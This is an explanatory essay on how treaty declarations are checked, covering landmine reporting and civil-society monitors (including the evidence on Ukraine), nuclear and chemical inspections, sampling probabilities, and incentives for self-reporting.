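Marking an entry "unchanged" tells readers nothing if the earlier report was also empty. Barbados last reported to the Mine Ban Treaty in 2003, and that report contained nothing about laws to enforce the ban. The Bahamas described such laws as "not applicable" in its most recent report, from 2009. If Barbados filed a new report and marked its laws "unchanged", the treaty's submission rate would rise by 0.6 percentage points, but readers would know no more than before.

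A state can also file a report and leave out the one subject readers need an update on. In 2013 the Gambia reported keeping 100 mines for permitted purposes. It filed again in 2020, but that report gave no information about retained mines. The Gambia would have counted as a filer in 2020, even though its figure for retained mines would still have been seven years old.

Old figures like this one remain in official totals. The progress report counts 58 states that keep mines for permitted purposes, but 22 of them filed no update in 2025. Tanzania's 1,780 mines, for example, come from a 2009 report, and 830 of those had already been deactivated. Readers can't tell from the total how many of the mines still exist.

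An annual submission rate does not show how long a state has gone without filing. Belarus last filed in 2024 and Antigua and Barbuda in 2000, yet each counts as one missing report in 2025. Belarus may have been late or missed a single year, but Antigua and Barbuda's last declaration is so old that it is very little evidence of the country's present situation.

An annual submission rate of about half also does not show whether the same members report every year. If members took turns, readers would have a report from each of them within two years. Early figures suggest that they do not. In December 2014, the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2014) recorded that 49 per cent of members had sent every annual report due, 18 per cent had reported irregularly, and 33 per cent had never sent one. The members that had never reported left a lasting gap in the treaty's information, despite reminders.

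### Whether reporting changes conduct

Submission rates would matter more if reporting made governments behave better. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons studied this question for the United Nations Convention against Torture, whose members report periodically to a committee of independent experts. *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights* (2015) examined which governments filed and assessed the quality and responsiveness of their reports. Governments were more likely to file if their neighbours did, if they were committed to human rights, and if they had capable institutions. Democracies, especially new ones, tended to write better reports.

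In a later article, *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), Creamer and Simmons used data on the reports and concluded that the reporting process helped to reduce torture. They argued that a report and the committee's review of it give local groups, journalists and legislators information they can use to put pressure on their government. As evidence, they pointed to press coverage, legislative activity, and "shadow reports", in which civil-society groups send the committee their own account.

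The difficulty is that states willing to reform also report better. A country might elect a reforming government whose ministers retrain the police, open the prisons to visitors, and put a capable official in charge of the overdue report to the committee. Torture then falls and the report improves in the same year, but the election caused both. Researchers can adjust for things they can measure, such as how democratic a country is, but it is much harder to adjust for how determined its ministers are. The 2015 findings make this worry more serious because they show that commitment and capacity influence which states report at all.

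Even if the effect is real, a higher submission rate might not produce it under the weapons treaties. Creamer and Simmons studied reporting combined with a review in which independent experts question a government about its report. The Mine Ban Treaty has no comparable review. A report made up of ticked boxes also gives journalists and legislators very little to use. The research is therefore better evidence for the value of detailed reports followed by public questioning than for the value of a high submission rate.

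There is still a good case for requiring reports even when they contain little information. To file each year, a government needs someone who knows the deadline and whom to ask in the army, and that person may still be in the job when there is something important to report. In 2021 the United Kingdom reported finding previously unknown cluster munitions, and destroyed them. Afghanistan finished destroying its known stockpile in 2014 and later destroyed further items. A standing duty to report gives a government a routine way to correct an old declaration without having to decide whether the discovery is too embarrassing to disclose.

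The content of reports can also improve once a state is in the habit of reporting, but an annual submission rate would not measure this. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counted 19 states whose reports on 2024 broke down by gender and age the people they had taught about the danger of mines, up from eight in 2019.

The argument that reporting builds capable offices is stronger than the evidence for it. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' review document describes reporting as an increasingly recognised way to strengthen coordination within governments and raise money, but one that states underuse. It also attributes poor reporting to weak coordination and a lack of capacity, so regular reports may be as much a result of a competent office as a cause of one. Only three governments asked for support with their reports in the 2025 cycle.

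### Questions to ask of a published rate

According to the same review document, reporting under the Convention on Cluster Munitions averaged 64 per cent of "the 112 required submissions" over the period the document covers. Anyone relying on that number, or a similar one from another disclosure regime, needs answers to the following questions.

- Which reports were due? The figure of 112 is the membership in 2026. Nigeria, South Sudan and Vanuatu joined during the period and Lithuania left, so the number of reports due was not 112 every year.
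- When did the count stop? On-time filing reached only 46 per cent in the earlier part of the period, so many of the reports in the average were late.
- What counts as a report? A cover page with eleven ticked boxes does.
- Which states are missing, and what do they still have to do? The review document lists ten affected states that have reported every year on teaching people about the danger. The gaps are therefore mostly elsewhere, though the five states that have never filed an initial report could have stockpiles or contaminated land that nobody has declared.
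- Do the same states file every year? An average of 64 per cent could come from two-thirds of the members filing every time, or from nearly all of them filing two years in three.
- Could readers see the reports, and could they compare them with the previous year's? The average includes reports with detailed tables and reports with only a general description.
- Did anyone check the contents against evidence from outside the government? A false report raises the average as much as a true one.

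## How civil-society monitors check what states report

A civil-society monitor is a non-governmental body that gathers its own evidence and publishes it alongside the official reports. Two such monitors assess the Mine Ban Treaty every year. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor covers almost everything the treaty bans or requires, from mine production to help for survivors, while Mine Action Review concentrates on the survey and clearance of mined land. Neither has legal powers, and both work from what governments publish, what people in mined areas tell them, and what soldiers post online.

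### How the Monitor works

The campaigners who had pressed for the treaty set up the Monitor in June 1998, nine months before the treaty took effect. They wanted independent reporting alongside the reports that governments would soon write about themselves. The project began covering cluster munitions in 2008 and adopted its present name in 2010. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes it as a form of civil-society verification, but not a formal inspection regime.

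Civil-society monitors do some verification in the strict sense, but much of their other work is compiling what governments have reported. This makes the reports easier to use but doesn't confirm that they are accurate.

An editorial team of twelve worked on the 2025 edition from January to October. More than a dozen researchers, covering over 30 countries, sent in material with help from local campaigners. A committee of five non-governmental organisations then reviewed the text with the team leaders and campaign staff. Mark Hiznay, who represented Human Rights Watch on the committee, was also on the team that wrote about mine use and production, so the review was not fully separate from the writing.

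The Monitor's researchers start with Article 7 reports, statements at treaty meetings and other official records. In Colombia they use a government database, which logged 1,007 incidents of mine use in 2024. Elsewhere they depend more on partners. A Pakistani peace organisation counted 43 incidents involving antipersonnel mines in 2024, up from 22 the year before. A human rights group in Myanmar passes on villagers' accounts of who laid nearby mines. The Monitor sometimes runs field missions, but not in war zones.

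The Monitor asks governments for comments and corrections, and some provide more than that. Thailand gave the campaign a copy of its evidence against Cambodia, and Thailand's ambassador to the United Nations gave an interview. The Monitor also revises its own figures. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data* (2026) covered 40 countries and included a warning that the numbers would change as more annual reports arrived. By November the count covered at least 54 countries and areas, according to Human Rights Watch (2026).

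Nine governments, the Holy See and private donors helped pay for the 2025 edition. All of the states except the United States belonged to the treaty, so the Monitor takes money from members whose conduct it assesses. It states that its donors are not responsible for the content and do not necessarily endorse it. The United States paid only for research on subjects such as casualties and clearance, not for the research into who makes, supplies and uses mines, which that year covered American transfers to Ukraine.

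### Claims the Monitor cannot confirm

The Monitor's choice of verbs indicates how confident its editors are in a claim. The 2025 edition states without qualification that Myanmar's army lays antipersonnel mines. The Monitor's researchers had reviewed photographs of army-made mines that armed groups captured in every month from January 2022 to August 2025. A defence ministry official had also told them in 2019 that small army units lay mines around their positions.

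The editors were more careful about the Thai–Cambodian border. They reported the new mines there as a Thai allegation that Cambodia denied, even though a British mine expert had told Reuters that the mines in the photographs had been in the ground for a few months at most. The expert's opinion is good evidence against Cambodia's claim that the mines were old, but it doesn't show who laid them, and the Thai army had taken some of the pictures.

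Several armed groups use improvised mines in the Sahel, a region of Africa. The editors discussed the region's countries together because reports were sparse and researchers could not get in to verify them.

Researchers can use images as evidence if they can geolocate them by matching buildings, roads or hills in a picture with satellite images of a known place. The 2026 edition used geolocated images to support its statement that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran that March, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). The editors listed the United States only as "possibly" a recent user.

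A report's publicity can omit this caution. The National (2026) noted that the 2026 edition left mine use on the Thai–Cambodian border unconfirmed. Yet in its release on the same edition, Human Rights Watch wrote that mines "were increasingly used in border conflicts" and named Cambodia and Thailand among the countries involved. The edition itself is a better basis than the release for judging whether Cambodia broke the treaty.

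### Mine Action Review's grades

Mine Action Review's annual assessment, *Clearing the Mines*, scores each country's progress with survey and clearance against the action plans that treaty members adopt every five years. It also makes detailed recommendations. The scores and recommendations are more useful to a donor or a national mine action authority than a general verdict on compliance would be.

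Ukraine's entry shows both the value of this approach and the trouble with grades. Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mines* rates the country's performance as "Poor", but in 2025 Ukraine cancelled 24.09 square kilometres of suspected mined land after non-technical surveys, having cancelled none in recent years, and cleared considerably more land than in 2024. The recommendations include checking the quality of clearance more thoroughly and letting operators use explosives sooner. A reader who saw only the grade would miss the improvement. Watchdogs that score AI companies have the same problem.

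The two monitors can also differ in how much evidence they require before making an accusation. Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations* (2025) treated Ukraine's use of mines as an established and grave breach. The Landmine Monitor's summary, published at about the same time, referred only to "increasing indications" of use on an unclear scale. However, a later passage in the same edition of the Landmine Monitor lists Ukraine among the states whose new use it had identified.

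### Ukraine's claim that it makes no mines

In its Article 7 report of April 2025, Ukraine stated that "Ukraine did not and does not produce anti-personnel mines". In another section, it wrote in capital letters that nobody produces them in Ukraine. The government had taken the same position since at least 2009, when it also promised never to produce them. Evidence could contradict this claim, unlike a blank or a ticked box.

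The International Campaign to Ban Landmines compared this claim with what Ukrainians were posting online. A video from March 2024 showed antipersonnel mines for sale at 100 hryvnias (about $2.50) each for orders of a thousand. On 3 December 2024, a Telegram channel announced that people connected with Aidar, a Ukrainian military unit, had begun making mines on 3D printers in their own workshop. The channel was collecting money for parts to make 10,000 more. Two days later it was still 63,000 hryvnias short, and in March 2025 it told donors that work was under way and there would be enough to share with other units.

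Further evidence came from the French newspaper *Le Monde*. In April 2025, the month of Ukraine's report, it described a unit on the Zaporizhzhia front that made mines for drones to drop. The unit's commander talked about its homemade antipersonnel mines.

People raising money may exaggerate what a workshop produces, and none of the Monitor's researchers inspected a workshop. But these Ukrainians were contradicting their own government and had little reason to invent a breach of the treaty. Russian sources also described one of the printed mines, which they had found on the ground. They called it the "Soap Dish", while Ukrainian sources called it the "Wing".

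The sentence in capitals covers the whole country, so it cannot be defended by arguing that volunteers, rather than the state, made these mines. That argument could defend the first sentence, but only at a stretch. At least one of the producers claimed to take its requests directly from the military.

The dates also matter, because production that began after the April 2025 report would not make it false. According to the 2025 edition, the organisation that claimed military requests had begun mass production by January 2025. The 2026 edition gives June 2025 as the date for DrukArmy, apparently the same organisation, according to TASS's *Kiev produces, uses prohibited mines in breach of its commitments* (2026). TASS is the Russian state news agency and so speaks for a party to the war, although the passages it quotes closely match the previous edition. If June is correct, DrukArmy's mines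 show that Ukraine broke the ban but not that its report was wrong when filed. The case against the report would then depend mainly on the earlier sales video, the Aidar workshop and the unit in Zaporizhzhia.

### Evidence that Ukraine used mines

Location matters more for establishing whether Ukrainian forces used mines than whether Ukraine made them. Ukrainian units posted videos that appear to show drones dropping antipersonnel mines near Russian positions. The Monitor said it could not verify the exact location in any of its examples from 2024 and 2025. Without a location, researchers can't send anyone to look for remnants after the front has moved, or tell whether two videos show the same attack.

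The type of mine can help to identify who laid it. In January 2025, a few weeks after the United States announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, posts showed Ukrainian soldiers handling American artillery shells that scatter such mines. Russian channels later published pictures of the same type of mine on the ground in the Kursk and Kharkiv regions. The pictures fit the earlier posts, but the channels had an interest in accusing Ukraine, and the Monitor could not confirm where the pictures were taken. The PFM-1, a small plastic mine that rockets or drones can scatter, is less useful for identifying who laid it because both armies have stocks of it.

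The evidence is firmer for Izium. Human Rights Watch alleged in 2023 that Ukrainian rockets had scattered PFM mines there in 2022, while Russia occupied the city. After Ukraine retook the area, the organisation's researchers could visit. They interviewed more than 100 people and linked at least 11 civilian casualties to the mines. A mine clearer later photographed a rocket's warhead section with the handwritten Ukrainian word for "from" and a name connected to a Kyiv organisation. A photograph posted in August 2022 shows what Human Rights Watch identified as the same section, with matching handwriting and factory markings. A United Nations inquiry also concluded that Ukrainian forces had likely used such mines there.

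The monitors' wording became firmer during 2026. In June, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026) described Ukraine's production and use of mines as clear violations "if confirmed". By November, the 2026 edition had dropped that condition and found that Ukraine was producing and using mines in violation of the treaty. The passage on production that TASS quotes still contains the words "indicating" and "apparently", which suggests that a growing body of similar evidence, rather than one decisive discovery, persuaded the editors. That evidence is convincing on whether Ukraine made and used mines, but much weaker on how many.

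Ukraine's claim that it did not produce antipersonnel mines was unusually easy to test. The treaty bans all such mines, so the Monitor did not have to show that Ukraine had exceeded a limit. Mines can also be identified from photographs by their shape and markings, and the soldiers and fundraisers posted about them because they wanted publicity. Because the government had published a flat denial, these posts were evidence of a false report as well as a breach of the treaty.

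### Ukraine's defence and the other members' response

Ukraine told treaty meetings in June 2024 and June 2025 that it was complying with its obligations. But it also argues that the Russian advance forces it to lay mines, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Landminen* (2026). Mine Action Review acknowledges that Russia uses mines on a far greater scale, but does not accept this as an excuse.

On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukraine would withdraw from the treaty, but a withdrawal could not take effect until the war ended. On 18 July 2025 Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation, and by August 2026 it had still not submitted a withdrawal.

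An explanatory note to the Ukrainian bill set out the legal argument. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes lets a state suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine said it had joined the mine ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. On this view, Russia's invasion removed the basis on which Ukraine had agreed to give up mines.

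The International Campaign to Ban Landmines responded to Ukraine's suspension of the mine ban by saying that members accept the ban "under any circumstances", cannot attach reservations to it, and cannot leave during an armed conflict. Ukraine had therefore agreed to follow the ban in wartime, whoever started the war. The campaign also argued that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's argument in wartime. This is a weaker reason to reject the suspension than the wording of the ban itself, because Article 73 says only that the Vienna Convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities.

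The other members rejected it in December 2025. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among those that sent formal objections to the Secretary-General, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. The annual meeting's final report, which members agreed on after difficult negotiations, also called on Ukraine "to further engage within the framework of the Convention". The report settled which rules apply to Ukraine but did not declare that Ukraine had broken them.

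### What the monitors cannot see

The monitors have no right to enter a depot or workshop. Ukraine's mine production became known because the people involved advertised it. A ministry that made mines in a guarded factory would probably leave far less evidence for researchers to find.

Monitors depend on the reports they are supposed to check, particularly for stockpiles. The 2025 edition counted 62 members that keep mines for training and research, while the treaty's progress report counted 58. Neither total is based on an independent count of the mines. The edition also noted a large fall in the area that members cleared in 2024 and said that nobody had explained it satisfactorily. Monitors can notice such a fall in the official totals but may have no other data to explain it.

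Coverage is thinnest in the most closed countries. The Monitor learns about new mines in North Korea largely from the media and the authorities in South Korea, the North's adversary. In eastern Iran, local groups say that the Revolutionary Guards lay mines on smuggling routes, but researchers find it hard to tell when the mines were laid. In Myanmar, outlets close to the army and opposition outlets each report the other side's mines. Very few incidents appear in both, so researchers can seldom check one side's account against the other's.

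Funding is another weakness. Ruth Bottomley, who leads the Monitor's research on funding, told UN News that mine action relied heavily on a few large donors and that the United States had frozen its funding across the sector in 2025. She was talking about money for clearance and aid, not the Monitor's own budget, but the people who clear mines and help survivors also supply the Monitor with information. Having fewer of them in the field would probably mean the Monitor receives fewer reports.

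The Monitor's most awkward limit is that it belongs to a campaign. Human Rights Watch co-founded the campaign, investigated Izium, helped write and review the Monitor's findings, and lobbies governments about them. *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025), its announcement of the 2025 edition, called for "strong and immediate action" by member countries. A government under criticism can reasonably ask whether people who want the ban to succeed will judge ambiguous evidence fairly.

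Sceptical readers can use the monitors' footnotes to check many of the claims themselves instead of relying on the campaign's word. The 2025 edition's chapter on the ban has more than 200 footnotes, many of which lead to the original post, statement or photograph. The editors also acknowledge that they are short of time, money and sources.

The Monitor's findings on Ukraine are further evidence that donors do not control what it reports. All nine governments that helped to fund the 2025 edition had condemned Russia's mine use in Ukraine or expressed concern about it, and one of them had supplied Ukraine with mines. The Monitor still reported on both the transfers and Ukraine's conduct. This does not rule out a campaigner's readiness to see violations, which readers have to judge from the evidence in each case.

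### Detecting a breach and ending it

Exposure has not stopped Ukraine from making or using mines. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch told the other treaty members that Ukraine had sent no Article 7 report that year and had given no results from the inquiry it promised in 2023. The group asked the treaty's compliance committee and other members to press Ukraine to investigate and to stop. The missing report leaves monitors with less official information than before, including no new figure for a stockpile that Ukraine last put at close to 3.4 million mines. The war and the dispute over suspension may explain the lack of reporting better than embarrassment does.

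Greece has made some progress, but more slowly. The monitors have repeatedly pointed out that it missed its deadline for destroying its stockpile. In 2024 it began sending mines to Croatia to be destroyed. The 2025 edition recorded a pause in the shipments, though Human Rights Watch later welcomed significant progress made that year. Greece still had mines in 2026. The reminders may have helped, but nobody has shown that they caused the shipments.

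The withdrawals by Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland tested whether evidence and publicity could change governments' minds. These governments gave formal notice between June and August 2025, and the last departure took effect on 20 February 2026. A state may leave in peacetime, so monitors had no breach to detect.

The evidence against withdrawal included military assessments, which were stronger than a general appeal to humanity. The Monitor recorded that Latvia's armed forces had advised against withdrawal in January 2024, partly because they had more effective weapons. That December, Estonia's commander said his country did not currently need to leave, and Finland's defence forces had written in 2022 that they did not see antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. Campaigners also presented a petition with more than 80,000 signatures, but all five countries left.

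The governments argued that the threat from Russia had grown and that their forces needed more options. A military assessment from 2022 or 2024 is not a full rebuttal, but it makes it harder to claim that the armed forces had always wanted mines. Tamar Gabelnick, the campaign's director, told The National that the withdrawals "do not define the treaty" and pointed out that Lebanon had joined during a conflict.

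Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million antipersonnel mines, more than a quarter of the 55 million that treaty members have destroyed since the ban began. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. The Monitor can track these programmes, as it already does for countries that never joined the treaty. Its list of non-member states that make mines or reserve the option to do so grew from 12 in 2025 to 15 in 2026. But Poland and Finland no longer have to submit Article 7 reports, so the Monitor may have no official figures to compare with its own. Either country could still report voluntarily, as Laos, which has never joined, promised to do in 2024.

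## Checking declarations by inspection, and how much checking is enough

Unlike the landmine monitors, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have a legal right to enter the places a state declares, where they can count and measure what is there. In both Iraq and Syria, however, they saw much of what the government had left out of its declarations only after it had lost a war or fallen.

### How nuclear inspectors test a declaration

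Most states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the agreement, the state declares its nuclear material, such as enriched uranium and plutonium, and the facilities that hold it. Facility operators keep accounts of the material, and the state reports the totals to the IAEA.

Inspectors first compare the operator's books with the state's reports. They then count the containers, weigh some of them, and measure the radiation from some to confirm that the contents match the label. They may also send small samples to a laboratory. Before leaving, they often install seals and cameras. If a seal is unbroken on the next visit, they don't need to measure the contents again.

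These methods work well for detecting material missing from a declared store, but much less well for finding an undeclared one. Until the early 1990s, the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* dates the exposure of this flaw to 1991, when Iraq's undeclared nuclear work came to light.

Inspectors could have checked every container on Iraq's original list without learning about its work on converting and enriching uranium, which it had never reported. Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors had been visiting its declared facilities. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors much wider powers. Satellite or aerial images from other governments led them to an army barracks that held equipment Iraq had moved from a site called Tarmiya. Iraq obstructed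 the inspection but promised full access after the head of the IAEA came to protest. On 7 July 1991, it issued a new declaration that included the uranium work.

Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's member governments reaffirmed that inspectors had to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This gave inspectors a clear duty but few new ways to carry it out. The IAEA therefore ran a programme called "93 + 2" to find better ways of detecting secret nuclear work. In May 1997 its board approved the result, a model for an Additional Protocol that each state can add to its safeguards agreement.

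A state that accepts the protocol must report its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the buildings on its nuclear sites, and any manufacture of sensitive equipment, such as parts for enrichment centrifuges, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles, which can reveal enrichment even after the machines are gone. The extra information also gives inspectors more to cross-check. For example, if a state declares a factory that makes centrifuge parts, inspectors can ask where the centrifuges are.

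The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states during 2024, and 137 of them had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. For 75 of the 137, it concluded that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material. Even the stronger conclusion is a judgement that inspectors looked widely and found no sign of hidden work, which doesn't prove that none exists.

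Accepting the protocol is also voluntary. According to the IAEA, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force on 30 June 2025.

Inspectors who have only the older powers can miss a hidden programme for years, as they did in Iran. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), a think tank, the IAEA confirmed Iran's secret centrifuge work in February 2003 and then found that Iran had concealed nuclear activities for twenty years, including uranium enrichment and plutonium separation.

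Inspectors also need the host state's cooperation to use their rights. The IAEA (2025) told its board in November 2025 that inspectors had returned to many of the Iranian facilities unaffected by the June military attacks, but that full inspection had not resumed. It has also said that it can't provide assurance that Iran's nuclear programme is exclusively peaceful until Iran helps resolve the open questions. When a state refuses to cooperate, inspectors can't rule out a hidden weapons programme, though the refusal doesn't prove that one exists.

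### Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare any chemical weapons they hold, the plants that made them, and industrial sites that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared sites and watch states destroy their weapons. A member can also request a challenge inspection of a place in another member's territory, whether or not that state has declared it.

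Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, soon after a sarin attack killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared a stockpile, and ships took the chemicals abroad in 2014. The OPCW (2026) reports that other members have since destroyed all the declared chemicals that left the country.

That was a considerable achievement, but it covered only what Syria had declared. The government of Bashar al-Assad amended its initial declaration 20 times without satisfying the inspectors, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). An amendment can be a sign of honesty, as when a ministry finds forgotten weapons and reports them, but 20 amendments are hard to explain that way. The OPCW concluded that Syria had tried to mislead other countries about the scale of its programme.

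A specialist OPCW team began working through the gaps in 2014. By early 2026 it had reported 26 outstanding issues and had been able to resolve only seven of them.

The most serious evidence of an omission came from attacks. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had twice used sarin against the town of Ltamenah in 2017, three years after the declared chemicals had left. Syria must therefore have kept some sarin or made more, as Al-Bab (2025), a blog on the Middle East, points out. The other members gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and any weapons it still had. When Syria missed the deadline, the members suspended its voting rights.

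After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government promised to help OPCW inspectors. In May 2026 the inspectors searched several "high-priority undeclared locations" with its support and found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that the inspectors also recovered documents. These can matter more than finding additional munitions, because they may show how many weapons the old government made and where the rest went.

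The inspection system seems to deserve only limited credit for this discovery. Hawach, an analyst quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, argues that the new government is cooperating because it wants sanctions relief and better foreign relations, not because outside enforcement finally worked. However, the OPCW had kept its list of unanswered questions open for more than a decade, so its inspectors knew what to ask when a willing government took over.

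### Biological weapons reports without routine inspection

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 agreed to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The convention has no inspectorate, and nobody routinely visits a laboratory to check that its entry is accurate.

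Shearer, Potter and colleagues say these reports have given limited assurance because few states take part, the contents may be inaccurate or incomplete, and hardly anyone analyses the reports. Access is also limited, because the United Nations' *CBM Report Submissions* publishes a state's report only if that state consents.

Inspection would be harder for biological weapons than for nuclear material, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous organism from a tiny sample and a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons programme. An inspector who found a fermenter would still have to judge what it was for. Inspection would still be worthwhile, because a visit could show that a declared vaccine plant makes vaccines, or that a laboratory is much larger than its government reported.

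Governments negotiated a verification protocol in the 1990s, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Progress since then has been slow. A United Nations official told members in August 2025 that the report forms had not changed since 2011. In 2022 the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate includes verification and allows for legally binding measures (reproduced in UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, 2026). The group was still meeting in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

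### How many claims to test

Inspectors can rarely test everything, so they need to know what a sample can tell them. Suppose a report contains N claims, of which k are false, and a checker picks n of them at random. The chance that the checker tests at least one false claim is:

1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n claims from N. If k of the N claims are false, C(N − k, n) is the number of ways to choose n claims that are all true. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of missing every false claim, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of testing at least one false claim.

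If a report makes 60 claims and three are false, the first claim a checker picks has a 57 in 60 chance of being true. If it is true, the next has a 56 in 59 chance, and so on. The chance that ten picks are all true is about 57 per cent, so the chance of testing at least one false claim is about 43 per cent. The table gives the result for other samples from the same 60 claims.

| False claims among the 60 | Test 10 | Test 20 | Test 30 |
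| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17% | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 43% | 71% | 88% |
| 6 | 68% | 92% | 99% |

A checker who tests a small sample of claims will probably catch a report that is false in many places, but will probably miss a single false claim. If only one claim is false, testing half of the report gives at best an even chance of finding it. When one claim is much more important than the rest, as a stockpile total is, the checker should test it every time and sample from the others.

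A longer report does not need a proportionately larger sample if the share of false claims stays the same. If 30 of 600 claims are false, testing 30 gives about a 79 per cent chance of including at least one false claim, compared with 88 per cent for a sample of the same size from the shorter report. But if only three of the 600 were false, the chance would fall to about 14 per cent.

The formula depends on assumptions that often fail. One is that the author can't predict or influence which claims the checker will pick. If a ministry knows that inspectors never visit the northern depots, it can record the missing mines as stored there. Another is that the author can't correct a false claim between the announcement of a visit and the inspectors' arrival.

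The formula also assumes that a checker who tests a false claim recognises it as false. If the test catches a false claim only half the time, and three of 60 claims are false, testing 30 would expose at least one false claim about 58 per cent of the time, not 88. Doing each test properly can therefore help more than adding tests.

Finally, the formula covers only claims that are in the report. The list filed by the invented state of Varland omitted the border police's mines, so no sample from it, however large, could have included them. To find omissions, the inspector needs to sample from a list that the reporting office did not write, such as a register of all government warehouses.

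### Deciding how much is enough

A checker can base the sample size on the smallest breach that would matter. Nuclear inspectors do this with a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone could make a bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

If a store has 60 containers, each holding 2 kilograms of plutonium, a thief who wants 8 kilograms could empty four of them. For inspectors to have at least a 90 per cent chance of opening an empty one, the formula gives a sample of 26 containers. They would need to check more to raise that chance or to detect a smaller theft.

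A cleverer thief would take about 135 grams from every container. All 60 entries would then be false, so any sample would include false entries, but an inspector who only looked inside the containers or used a crude scale would miss the theft. Inspectors therefore combine quick checks on many items with precise measurements on a few.

No single probability of detection is right for every regime. A missing training mine can hurt someone, but a missing bomb's worth of plutonium could destroy a city, so it makes sense to pay for a much higher chance of finding the plutonium. The right probability also depends on what would deter the party being inspected. A 43 per cent chance of exposure might be enough to stop a company that would lose its licence, but do little to deter a government that expects only another letter.

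Inspectors also need to describe a clean sample carefully. If they test 30 of 60 claims and all are true, they can say that if three or more of the 60 were false, the sample would probably have included at least one of them, but they can't say that the other 30 are true. If they find one false claim, they should usually widen the check, because the original sample was meant to show whether there was a problem, not to find every instance of it.

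### When owning up pays

Inspection can also lead a party to report its own breach. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out the condition in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Let *s* be the penalty for a concealed breach, *p* the chance that the authority detects it, and *r* the penalty for a self-reported breach. A party that cares only about its average penalty will report the breach if *r* is no greater than *p* times *s*.

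Suppose a factory has illegally released a chemical. The fine for a concealed release is $1 million, and the regulator inspects one factory in five, so concealment costs the factory $200,000 on average. The factory saves money by reporting the release if the fine for a reported release is $150,000, but not if it is $300,000, even though $300,000 is 70% less than the fine for concealment.

A very low fine for reported breaches can make committing them worthwhile. A factory that could save $180,000 by neglecting its equipment would come out ahead if it could report the resulting release and pay $150,000, but not if it had to pay $200,000. Kaplow and Shavell therefore set the penalty for reported breaches equal to the expected penalty for concealing them. In their model, the same people commit breaches as before, but they all report them.

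The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to examine anyone who has confessed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 factories have had a release and each examination costs $5,000. Examining a fifth of all the factories costs $1 million. If the 100 report their releases, the regulator only has to examine a fifth of the other 900, which costs $900,000, and it collects a fine for every release instead of one in five.

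There still has to be a real chance of detection. If the regulator stopped examining the 900, *p* would fall to zero and nobody would have a reason to confess. Poor examinations also weaken the incentive. If inspectors overlook a quarter of the releases at the factories they examine, the expected cost of concealment falls from $200,000 to $150,000, and the fine for confessing has to fall with it.

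Kaplow and Shavell also considered breaches of differing severity. In their best scheme, the authority most often examines people who report no breach, and never examines those who admit to the worst breach. People with something to hide will usually report no breach, so they could lie safely if the authority trusted such reports.

Kaplow and Shavell list several reasons why people keep quiet in practice. The discount may be too small, or people may underestimate their chance of being caught. Some know that their breach would be unusually hard to detect. Others, like the foreign ministry in Varland, don't know that they have broken the rules, so no discount will make them report the breach.

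The model fits states less well than factories, because treaties rarely impose fines and a government's penalty may be embarrassment or lost aid. The Syrian case is still consistent with it. Disclosure would have hurt Assad's government, which would have had to admit to deceiving the other members, and perhaps to using sarin. Its successor could blame the old government and hope for relief from sanctions, so it had more to gain than to lose by disclosing.

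### What American companies disclosed

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run a scheme of this kind since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA can reduce or waive a company's penalty if the company finds a violation through its own checks, promptly reports it, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. The EPA also gives a loose assurance that it will not recommend prosecution. Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003.

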